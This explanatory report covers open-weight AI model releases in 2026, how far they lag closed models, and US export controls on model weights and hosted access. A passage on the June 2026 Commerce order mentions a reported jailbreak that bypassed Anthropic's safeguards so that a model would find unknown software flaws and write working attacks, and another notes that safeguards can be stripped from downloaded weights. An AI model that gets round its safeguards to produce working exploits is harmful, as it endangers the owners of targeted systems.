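Meta launched Muse Spark on 8 April 2026 but did not release its weights. Epoch AI's index gives it 155 points, close to the best closed models of that spring and above Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K2.6, released the same month, at 152. People who had built on Llama because they expected Meta to keep publishing its flagship model could not download the successor. Meta did release another model, Muse Glimmer, with open weights in August, according to the Hindustan Times.

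Chinese companies released the strongest open-weight models of the summer. Z.ai, which researchers from Tsinghua University founded in Beijing in 2019, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June under the MIT licence. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model* quotes the model card as offering the model with "no regional limits". Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) described GLM-5.2 as a rival to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in agentic work, where a model carries out many steps by itself, and said it cost about half as much to run, though American government testers later placed it lower.

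Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July, according to the newsletter roo. In Moonshot's own tests, it ranked behind two closed models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and ahead of the other models compared. Moonshot released the weights, as promised, on 27 July on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, according to Willison (2026) in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*.

The French company Mistral AI followed the same sequence with Mistral Large 4. On 6 October it made a preview available through its interface and promised the weights by the end of the month. It released them on 29 October, after three more weeks of training that raised the model's scores in coding and cyber defence, according to *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026). The model has about a trillion parameters, 52 billion of them active. Mistral calls it the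 best open-weight model for coding. On a broader index by the firm Artificial Analysis, however, Mistral claims only the highest score among Western open-weight models and acknowledges in its model card that Chinese ones are ahead, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*.

### Licences that charge the competition

K3 and Mistral Large 4 both came with stricter terms than their predecessors. Moonshot released Kimi K2 in 2025 under the MIT licence, with the added condition that a product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue display the model's name. The K3 licence also requires a business that sells access to models, and whose group takes in more than $20 million over twelve months, to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. Willison credits Moonshot for calling K3 "open weight" and never "open source".

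Mistral published Large 3 under Apache 2.0 in December 2025 without information about its training data, according to the European Open Source AI Index's *Mistral Large 3*. For Large 4, Mistral wrote its own version of the MIT licence. Companies may still fine-tune the model and use it in their business, but anyone offering it to others as a service needs a commercial licence from Mistral.

These clauses protect the developer's revenue from other hosts. A hospital or a university can still run the model for its own work without paying. On the day K3's weights came out, seven companies offered the model through OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, and most charged the same as Moonshot. Hosts that were free to undercut Moonshot would normally charge less. The matching prices on the first day may therefore mean that the hosts had to pay Moonshot a share, although they may simply have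 copied its price list.

The table shows what the public received with each release. "Unrestricted licence" means anyone may use, change, share and sell the model for any purpose, with at most minor conditions such as keeping the copyright notice.

| Model | Weights | Training data | Full training code | Unrestricted licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | Yes, in full after nine months | No | No | Yes |
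| GPT-3 (2020) | No | No | No | No |
| GPT-NeoX-20B (2022) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OPT-175B (2022) | For approved researchers | No, but Meta named the sources | Yes | No: research only |
| BLOOM (2022) | Yes | In part | Yes | No: bans listed uses |
| LLaMA (2023) | For approved researchers, then leaked | No, but Meta named the sources | No | No: research only |
| Llama 2 and 3 (2023–24) | Yes | No | No | No: the largest companies need permission |
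| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| gpt-oss (2025) | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Muse Spark (2026) | No | No | No | No |
| GLM-5.2 (2026) | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | Yes | No | No | No: large hosting businesses need an agreement |
| Mistral Large 4 (2026) | Yes | No | No | No: hosting for others needs a licence |

Volunteers with no product to sell made GPT-NeoX, the only model with "yes" in every column. The companies that came later released better models but published less of what a rival would need to rebuild them.

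### Why developers published

Researchers published BERT, GPT-NeoX and OPT largely because their field expects results that others can check. That motive weakened once the models became products. Meta wanted outside programmers to build on its designs, DeepSeek wanted talent and reputation, and Mistral sells what it calls sovereign AI, systems that European customers can run under their own control. None of these reasons obliges a company to publish its next model, and Meta launched the closed Muse Spark less than two years after Zuckerberg's essay.

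Developers have mostly used safety as a reason to withhold models, though the danger they name has changed. OpenAI worried about fake text in 2019, and by 2026 the main concern was hacking. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and said the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks of testing. It then released them under the MIT licence. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this delay with the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before they can use the models most capable of such work. The delay gave Z.ai's security partners time to test the model, but it was much shorter than the nine months OpenAI took to release GPT-2 in full, a far weaker model.

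### How far behind open models are

The release lag is the time between a closed model reaching some level of capability and an open-weight model matching it. The main measurements come from Epoch AI, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government.

Epoch AI calculated that the best open-weight model lagged the leading closed model by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the open-weight model with the highest index score up to then and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. The lag was the time since that date.

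"Not significantly better" is a lenient test. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch AI draws many random samples from its benchmark results and recalculates the index for each. An open model counts as caught up if it beats the closed one in at least 5 per cent of the samples. If the open model must instead have the higher best-estimate score, the average lag becomes six months.

The two tests give different lags for Kimi K2.6, which came out on 20 April 2026 with a score of 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 153.5 on 18 November 2025, so by the stricter test K2.6 was at least five months behind on its first day. Under the lenient test, K2.6 needs to beat Gemini 3 Pro in only one sample out of twenty to count as level with it, and Epoch AI then measures the lag from a later closed model. The lag also grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, and the average includes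 this wait.

The gap in points is simpler to calculate because it requires comparing only the two best models on a given date. It averaged 8 points, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 7 to 11. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found a lag of three months and a gap of about 7 points.

CAISI uses a method from school testing, called item response theory. It gives each model *i* a capability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

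pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

A model whose capability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI finds the values that best fit all the results and converts them to a scale like chess Elo ratings, on which 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. CAISI rated DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 and GPT-5.5, the best American model in that comparison, at 1,260. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 14, so on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months older.

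CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Its overall capability matched that of GPT-5.2 from December 2025, and its hacking ability matched that of Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026.

AISI tested only cyber capabilities. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, it gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a weak cipher. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and V4 Pro about as well as one released five months before it. AISI also had the models attempt entire attacks on simulated company networks. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On that attack, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months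 older. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the cyber frontier even when it was released.

AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months in its unpublished tests of models from January to September 2025. It gives less weight to the network results because it has only a few such simulations, and none has active defenders.

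| Measurement | Capability | Open-weight models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | The best at each date since January 2023 | 3 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | The best at each date in 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter test |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |
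| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |

### Why the measurements differ

The choice of tests probably matters most. A developer can tune a model to do well on public benchmarks, and some of the questions may end up in the training data. Private tests are harder to prepare for. CAISI found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was level with models about two months older in DeepSeek's own results, but eight months behind on CAISI's set of tests, some of which are private.

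GLM-5.2 shows the same pattern. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 91 per cent, the same as Claude Opus 4.8. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, it scored 42 per cent, against 61 for Opus 4.8 and 78 for GPT-5.5. Z.ai had ranked the model between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

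Tuning may not explain all of this, because easy tests also hide differences between models. When nearly every model answers nearly every question correctly, the scores bunch together at the top. This had already happened with GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems that RedMonk (2026) includes in a history of open and closed models. By late 2024 DeepSeek's model matched Claude Sonnet on it at about 96 per cent, but that match is weak evidence of how the two compared on harder work.

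*How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public with private benchmarks and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Epoch AI's estimate of four months and CAISI's of eight differ by about the same factor. Epoch AI acknowledges that its figure may be too low because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests.

CAISI's figure also has a weakness, because a few tests can change it a lot. The newsletter Interconnects objects that PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles, have a very large effect on V4 Pro's rating. CAISI gives five subject areas equal weight, and ARC-AGI-2 was the only test it listed for abstract reasoning. V4 Pro scored 46 per cent on that test and Opus 4.6 scored 63. CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, so it did not pick them to make DeepSeek look bad. But its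 published results for GLM-5.2 include no abstract reasoning test, so the different mix of tests may partly explain the change from eight months to six.

The way testers run a model also affects its score. GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 per cent lower on CAISI's maths tests without an instruction that Z.ai recommends. AISI made no special effort to get the best results from the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. Testers who keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosts, and the LessWrong analysis warns that a badly configured host can make a model look worse than it is. Interconnects adds that CAISI and Epoch AI both test coding with a very simple set-up, while developers train their models to work inside fuller programs such as Claude Code.

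Finally, a lag in months can look small when the closed models have just made a large jump. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates from the Artificial Analysis index that GLM-5.2, with 51 points, matches a closed model from only 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model at that date, Claude Fable 5, had 60. In hacking, too, GLM-5.2 was about level with the closed models of February 2026, but in April Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest advances AISI had ever recorded. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's code into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21 per cent and Mythos Preview 57. AISI's lag of four to seven months measures how long open models took to reach the February level, and the institute warns that it does not predict how long they will take to reach the April level.

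Later tests suggest that it is taking longer. AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 and found it better at offensive hacking than GLM-5.2 but far behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. On 16 October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a new estimate of the lag in cyber capabilities, six to seven months, with GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model. That would put GLM-5.3, announced in August, level with the leading models of January or February, before the April advances.

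All of these measurements compare models that testers can use, but closed developers do not always release their best models. OpenAI showed o3's results almost four months before it released the model. Measuring the lag from public release leaves out those months, so the gap between open-weight models and the leading companies' best internal systems is probably larger than any of the published figures.

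## What have American export controls on AI models covered?

The United States has had one export control written specifically for model weights. The Biden administration issued it in January 2025 and exempted weights that anyone could download. The Trump administration declined to enforce it, and BIS removed it in November 2026. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used a private letter to stop a company from supplying two models to foreigners, but customers could use those models only through hosted access. American export controls have so far interrupted hosted access for nearly three weeks and have not blocked any known release of open weights.

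### Monitoring instead of restriction

In an October 2023 executive order on AI, President Biden told the Commerce Department to study powerful models with widely available weights. The NTIA carried out the study and reported in July 2024, a week after Meta released Llama 3.1. The agency advised the government to monitor such models but not to restrict them for the time being.

The NTIA based this advice on marginal risk, the danger a release adds beyond what existing models, tools and information allow. A model adds little danger by giving a recipe for a poison that a search engine can also find, but it adds more if it can correct the mistakes that usually stop a beginner. For the models of 2024, the NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently.

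It proposed that officials collect evidence on what models can do, compare it with thresholds for concern, and act if a model crosses one, possibly by restricting access to weights. Since open-weight models trail closed ones, tests of closed models can give officials some months of warning, but this helps only if they act before a developer publishes comparable weights.

### Entry 4E091

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule, in the Biden administration's last full week. Most of the rule concerned chips, but it also added entry 4E091 to the American control list, covering the weights of the most advanced closed models. BIS singled out the weights because others can often find a model's design and supporting code in public documents or work them out, whereas training new weights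 is much harder. Anyone who steals the weights can also copy them and send them anywhere instantly.

The entry covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used for any fine-tuning. BIS used training compute as a proxy for capability and believed that no existing model had exceeded the threshold. The law firm Perkins Coie estimated in *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) that the threshold was roughly double the compute used to train the most advanced models of the time.

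Training compute turned out to be a rough measure of capability. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which American testers rated level with GPT-5, used only about a tenth of the 10²⁶-operation threshold in pre-training. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, with 104 billion active parameters, would have needed about 160 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold, nearly five times as many as DeepSeek used. A developer with efficient methods could have built a strong closed model using far less compute than the threshold.

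An exporter needed a licence to send controlled weights to any recipient in any country, but an exception generally covered companies headquartered in the United States and 18 partners, including Britain, Japan, Germany and Taiwan. To use it, the exporter had to make sure that the recipient would store the weights under specified security measures and outside embargoed countries such as China and Russia. Exports to companies headquartered elsewhere still needed a licence, which BIS would refuse by default.

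Poland was not among the 18, so a Polish company that wanted a copy of an American model's weights would probably not have got one, although the American developer could have kept them in its own secure data centre in Warsaw. The Polish company could still have used the model through an app or a programming interface, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) placed no new restrictions on hosted access. BIS wanted customers abroad to benefit from American models while the weights stayed in places it trusted. It also let permanent employees of companies from the partner countries handle the weights without a deemed-export licence, whatever their nationality. The June 2026 order did the opposite on both hosted access and employees' nationality.

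### Models trained outside the United States

The entry also covered some models trained outside the United States. American export law applies to some foreign-made goods produced with American technology or equipment, under what lawyers call a foreign direct product rule. BIS wrote a new rule of this kind for model weights. If a developer in any country used chips subject to American export controls to train a closed model above the threshold, the weights fell under American jurisdiction.

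For example, suppose a French company had trained a closed model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP on Nvidia chips in France. It would have needed an American licence to send the weights to a customer in Brazil, and BIS would have presumed against granting it. If the company had published the weights instead, the entry would not have applied.

The entry also limited what Chinese companies could do with rented chips, as a lawyer explains in Mondaq's *Throwing Away The Toaster*. American rules already kept Chinese companies from buying the most advanced chips, but it was unclear whether the companies could rent them in other countries. When a cloud provider trains a model for a customer, the customer normally receives the weights. Under the Diffusion Rule, BIS presumed that certain services of this kind would lead to an unauthorised export of controlled weights. Providers therefore had to consider who would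 own a model as well as where the chips were.

### The three exclusions

The entry did not cover published weights, whatever the model's size. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) described this as its general practice and cited the NTIA's report in support. BIS also excluded two groups of closed models, because restricting the export of their weights made little sense if comparable weights were free to download.

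One exclusion from the entry covered models that a company had developed from published weights and then kept private, as long as the company's extra training did not exceed a limit. Perkins Coie gives the limit as 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25 per cent of the total, whichever is higher. A legal summary on Mondaq gives 10²⁵ operations or 10 per cent. The difference could determine whether a large fine-tuning project needed a licence.

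The other group was closed models less powerful than the strongest published one. BIS compared them by the number of training operations, according to the summary on Mondaq, so the threshold could rise as developers published larger models.

Suppose a company publishes the weights of a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, three times the original threshold. Every closed model trained with less compute than that would then be free of the entry. The limit on extra training rises too. If *P* is the compute behind the published model, *x* is the extra training and *s* is the permitted share of the total, then

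x ≤ s × (P + x), which gives x ≤ s × P / (1 − s)

If P = 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a 10 per cent share allows about 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP of extra training, and a 25 per cent share allows 10²⁶ FLOP. The table applies these numbers to six possible models.

| Model | Total training compute (FLOP) | Under 4E091? |
|---|---|---|
| The published model itself | 3 × 10²⁶ | No |
| Closed model, trained from scratch | 2 × 10²⁶ | No: below the strongest published model |
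| Closed model, trained from scratch | 4 × 10²⁶ | Yes |
| Closed version of the published model, with 2 × 10²⁵ of extra training | 3.2 × 10²⁶ | No |
| Closed version, with 6 × 10²⁵ of extra training | 3.6 × 10²⁶ | Yes at 10 per cent, no at 25 per cent |
| Closed version, with 1.5 × 10²⁶ of extra training | 4.5 × 10²⁶ | Yes |

The publisher could be from any country. If a Chinese company had released a large enough open-weight model, American companies would have been free to export closed models of the same size. This follows from the purpose of the control, since a Chinese military laboratory gains little from stealing a closed model if it can download an equally good one.

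Perkins Coie describes a narrower exclusion, which covers only closed models trained with less compute than the minimum needed to match the performance of the strongest published model. If better methods could match the model in the example with 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, only closed models trained with less compute than that would be exempt, and the one trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP would need a licence.

On this reading, an efficient open model might not raise the threshold at all. If a published model equaled the best closed ones but took only 10²⁵ FLOP to train, the minimum compute needed to match it would be at most 10²⁵, far below the original threshold, so the exclusion would exempt no additional models. American companies would still have to guard closed models that were no better than one anyone could download for free. Officials would also have had to estimate the minimum, which even a model's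 developers may not know.

### Licences and the meaning of "published"

The exclusion for published material is older and broader than the Diffusion Rule. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, technology or software is published once the public can obtain it "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", including through libraries, open conferences and public websites. Published material is not subject to the export regulations, apart from special provisions for some encryption software and for files that let a machine make guns.

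Under 4E091, a developer might have needed a licence to send its weights to one company in Warsaw, but not to post them online for anyone to download, including people in Moscow or Beijing. The law excludes published information partly because it is hard to contain and partly to protect open scientific exchange.

It is harder to say whether weights released under a restrictive licence count as published. According to the summary on Mondaq, that depends on the licence's terms. The regulation's test concerns restrictions on *further dissemination*, which means passing the material on, not restrictions on use.

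DeepSeek-R1 and GLM-5.2 clearly count as published, because their MIT licences let anyone copy and share the weights. Kimi K3 and Mistral Large 4 probably do too, because their licences mainly restrict businesses that sell hosted access, and a host does not give its customers the weights. Llama 3.2 is more doubtful, because its licence excludes European users from some versions, and a strict official could call that a restriction on who may receive the model.

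OPT-175B falls outside the definition because Meta gave the full-size weights only to researchers it had approved. The original LLaMA is the most awkward case, because anyone could download the weights after they leaked, but Meta's terms still forbade passing them on. A literal reading of the definition would keep those weights under control even though they were in practice public.

BIS appeared to take a generous view of which licences qualify, since its explanation of the Diffusion Rule referred to "open-weight models" in general, without separating permissive licences from restrictive ones. It never enforced the entry, so it never had to rule on a particular licence. The definition of "published" is still in force, though, and would matter again if officials used another export power against a developer, because those powers cover only items subject to the regulations. A developer that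 wants to be sure its weights count as published has good reason to choose a standard licence such as MIT or Apache 2.0.

### From non-enforcement to removal

BIS had given companies until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the Diffusion Rule. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind and replace the rule. The administration argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with other countries, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls*. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told his staff not to enforce the rule in the meantime.

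Two months later, in July 2025, the White House published America's AI Action Plan, which argued that start-ups can build on open models without depending on one provider, that businesses and governments can use them with data they cannot send to an outside company, and that academic research needs them. The plan also argued that open models have strategic value because they could become global standards, so the leading ones should be American and reflect American values.

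The Action Plan left the choice between open and closed release to developers and called for the government to create "a supportive environment" for open models. Its modest proposals included better access to computing power for start-ups and academics, and an NTIA-led effort to help small businesses adopt open models. It did not offer to compensate companies for the revenue they lose by publishing a frontier model.

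The Biden and Trump administrations thus reached similar practical conclusions about open weights. The NTIA tolerated them because it lacked evidence that they added enough danger to justify restrictions, and the Action Plan promoted them to encourage the world to use American technology. The two positions could diverge if the evidence changed. The NTIA's approach would justify restricting a dangerous enough model, but a government that promotes open models for strategic reasons might accept more risk to keep users from turning to Chinese ones.

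The text of the Diffusion Rule stayed in the federal code for another 18 months. In August 2026, the code's online version still contained the exception for partner countries, titled *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)*. Companies could ignore the licence requirement only because officials had promised not to enforce it.

A new rule on chips removed the entry on 19 November 2026. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists the other provisions it removed, including the jurisdiction over foreign models trained on American chips and the exception for partner countries. BIS wrote in the new rule that the old rule "has never been enforced", according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

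Since then the control list has had no entry specifically for model weights. BIS has partly replaced the entry's effect by regulating chips. Under the new rule, a company generally needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre abroad if the centre will provide more computing power than roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips to companies headquartered in China and other embargoed countries. Many Chinese companies had relied on such data centres after BIS restricted their chip purchases, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

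Chinese developers that lose access to rented chips under the chip rule may train smaller models later or take longer to train them. The United States could therefore reduce the supply of open weights without restricting their publication, although the effect depends on how many chips Chinese developers can get elsewhere.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreigners access to two models. Fable 5 was the most powerful model that Anthropic offered to the public. Mythos 5 was the latest version of a model that the company had limited to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. The order, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, use either model inside or outside the United States.

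The department used an is-informed letter, a private letter notifying one company that it needs a licence. Such letters let officials act quickly, without first writing an industry-wide rule. In 2022 the government used one to tell Nvidia that it needed a licence to send its best AI chips to China and Russia.

An American company had told senior officials that researchers had found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's technology. A user who bypassed them could reportedly get the model to find unknown software flaws and write working attacks on them. Anthropic maintained that the government had misunderstood a possible "jailbreak" of Fable 5, and its executives went to Washington to argue their case, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026).

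The order did not formally restrict American users, but Anthropic switched off both models for everyone because it could not block only foreign persons at short notice. A provider can estimate a user's location from an internet address, but it cannot determine citizenship or residency status from location. Company accounts make users harder to identify because many employees may share one.

The law firm Mayer Brown, in an analysis on Mondaq, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

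Neither legal basis fits the order well. Under the 2018 act, the government is supposed to identify emerging technologies through a process that includes several agencies and public comment. The regulation concerns intelligence services in particular countries, but the order covered every foreigner. Mayer Brown accepts that the reported hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for concern, but it found no precedent for using these grounds to impose a worldwide licence requirement.

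On 26 June, Lutnick exempted certain "trusted partners" from the requirement for Mythos 5. The exemption also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Anthropic said the government had approved the model for a group of American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The exemption did not cover Fable 5, which Anthropic had considered safe enough for the public, so Fable 5 remained unavailable after the more restricted Mythos 5 had partly returned.

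Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June. He wrote to Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, that BIS had evaluated the risk of diversion "now presented" by the models, according to News Anyway. Anthropic began restoring access the next day (Moon, 2026, *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*). It returned Fable 5 to its ordinary services but restored Mythos 5 only for a vetted group of American organisations.

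Anthropic could comply on the day it received the letter because it hosted both models itself. If it had published Fable 5's weights a month earlier, copies that others had downloaded would have kept working, and the weights, as published technology, would probably have fallen outside the export regulations.

For a foreign business, this is a strong practical argument for open weights. A downloaded model may be several months behind, but the American government cannot switch it off overnight by sending a letter. A government that fears a particular capability can use the same facts to argue that developers should offer the most dangerous models only as hosted services.

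### Why hosted access had not counted as an export

Until June 2026, American officials had generally not treated remote use of a computer system as an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that a company does not export software merely by letting a foreign customer use it over the internet. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes the reasoning that a provider of computing capacity "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user".

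That reasoning fits a hosted model well, because a customer abroad receives only the model's answers. BIS had made the same distinction in the Diffusion Rule, which required a licence for weights but added no restriction on programming interfaces.

In the letter to Anthropic, the Commerce Department treated access itself as a "release" of controlled technology. The regulations normally use that word for showing or explaining technology or source code to a foreign person. Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, adds that this was the first time the department had treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. The law defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, but the department did not identify which item the models were necessary for.

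The government could have made a better argument by pointing to the model's answers. If a foreign user asks for an attack on a piece of software and receives working code, useful technology has crossed a border even though the weights have not. The older opinions dealt with services that ran software or supplied computing power for a customer. A model that supplies expertise differs from those services in a way that matters for security. Mayer Brown suggests a similarly narrow reading, that BIS meant to address the models' offensive output and did not claim authority over AI models generally.

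However, this argument supports restricting certain answers better than it supports banning all access. Most of what a public model writes has nothing to do with hacking. The order cut off people who might have used Fable 5 to attack a network, but it also cut off lawyers who would have used it to draft contracts.

The Remote Access Security Act, a bill that had not become law, also weakened the government's position. It would have given BIS the power to regulate remote access to controlled items, a power the department had already claimed by letter. According to WilmerHale, BIS had campaigned for the bill, apparently on the assumption that it needed the new power.

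BIS went further in November, when it restricted remote access to advanced chips in foreign data centres, again without the new law. That rule regulated what holders did with physical chips already subject to American controls, whereas the Anthropic order had no comparable exported item. WilmerHale still doubts whether the 2018 act authorises every part of the chip rule.

### Legion LegalTech v. United States

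Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued the government on 23 June. It had built its product with Fable 5 and employed developers in Canada. The shutdown immediately cut off those developers, and Legion told the court it could not regain the competitive ground it was losing, according to NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access*. Anthropic was not a party to the case.

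Legion asked the federal court in Washington to set the order aside, arguing in part that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers under the statute. The 2018 act exempts most export-control decisions from the ordinary law under which courts review federal agencies, so a challenger usually has to show that officials acted outside the statute or against the Constitution. That is harder than showing that they made a poor decision.

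Arthur Rothrock, Legion's chief executive, said he had sued because of the precedent the order set. In Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*, he asked what would stop the government from doing the same to another company, such as OpenAI. The court never answered that question, because Legion voluntarily dropped its claims after the government withdrew the order, as Sawicki (2026) reported on 7 July in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*.

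The dispute therefore produced no ruling on whether hosted access can be an export or whether an AI model can be a controlled technology. The Commerce Department could try the same method again, and a company that received such a letter would have to choose between complying immediately and fighting a legal battle over untested questions. An order that lasts only a few weeks is especially hard to challenge because it may end before a court can decide.

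Mayer Brown proposes a more open procedure in its analysis on Mondaq. BIS could publish the technical features that cause concern and place models that have them in a holding category for technologies it has not yet classified. Developers would then know before a launch whether they needed a licence, and outsiders could more easily check whether officials treated companies alike. Equal treatment was a sensitive question in June because Anthropic was already fighting the administration in court over a decision to label it a supply-chain risk.

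### The voluntary review of August 2026

Ten days before the order against Anthropic, President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary cooperation between the government and AI companies on new frontier models. The cooperation began before officials had worked out the details. On 26 June another developer announced that, at the government's request, it would initially release its new models only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. It called this a short-term step while the government prepared a repeatable process.

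The administration finished its review framework in August but did not publish it. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free*, citing Axios, reports that the government would evaluate the hacking abilities of new models before their public release. The framework covered only closed, "state-of-the-art" models that pose a national security risk, and excluded open-weight models. Because the text was secret, outsiders could not tell what "state of the art" meant or how voluntary the process was. A company might well hesitate to refuse a request after the government had forced Anthropic to switch off two models.

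Tech Brew suggests two reasons for leaving out open weights. Anyone who downloads a model can strip out its safeguards, so reviewing them would achieve little. The administration also wants more American open models to compete with Chinese ones. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had recently said the government was "extremely interested" in ways to build American open-source AI.

The point about safeguards is true but does not justify the gap. Reviewers can test what a model can do without its safeguards, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss before publishing it. Such tests are more useful for open-weight models than for hosted ones, because a company can fix or withdraw a hosted model after launch. The commercial and strategic reason explains the exclusion better, because a review might delay American open releases while Chinese developers could publish without waiting for one.

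The strength of that reason depends on how long a review takes. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks of security testing and remained among the leading open-weight developers. A review of similar length would do little harm to an American developer, if officials kept to the deadline and did not use requests for more time as an informal ban.

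## Could a government forbid the publication of model weights?

The US government could probably forbid the publication of some model weights if it wrote the rule carefully, but it has never tried, and no court has ruled on the question. Published weights are outside export control only because of the published exclusion, a regulation that BIS can change. Firmer protection would have to come from the First Amendment, which forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech". The closest precedents concern encryption programs and files for 3D-printing guns, and courts have treated the two differently.

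### Exceptions to the published exclusion

The current text of eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* has two exceptions. Published encryption software stays under the export regulations unless its source code meets certain conditions. Some files for making firearms, or the frame or receiver that forms a gun's core, also stay under the regulations if somebody has posted them online in a format "ready for insertion" into a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool. The gun exception does not cover the same design printed in a book.

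The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote the gun exception in January 2020, as it took over most civilian gun exports from the State Department. A court order that March kept the files with the State Department, and BIS took charge of them only after an appeals court lifted the order, according to its *Control of Firearms, Guns, Ammunition and Related Articles* (2021). The exception originally named one control-list entry for firearms, as the Code of Federal Regulations (2024) still showed, but an amendment in April 2024 raised the number to four. BIS wrote and amended the exception by regulation, without a new act of Congress.

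BIS could therefore add a third exception in a sentence or two, such as one for the weights of models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. That alone would not create a general licence requirement. BIS would also need either a new control-list entry, since it has removed 4E091, or private letters like the one it sent Anthropic in June 2026.

The gun exception also applies to files that are already online. If BIS wrote one for weights in the same way, each download from an American site to a foreign address could count as an export, even if the developer had published the model years earlier. American hosting sites might have to remove the files or block foreign users, but people abroad could still run copies they had already downloaded and share them from foreign servers.

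BIS has narrowed the exclusion with two exceptions, but the courts might not let it add one for weights. In the 1990s, the government controlled encryption software much more strictly, and an appeals court found those rules unconstitutional.

### Bernstein and Junger

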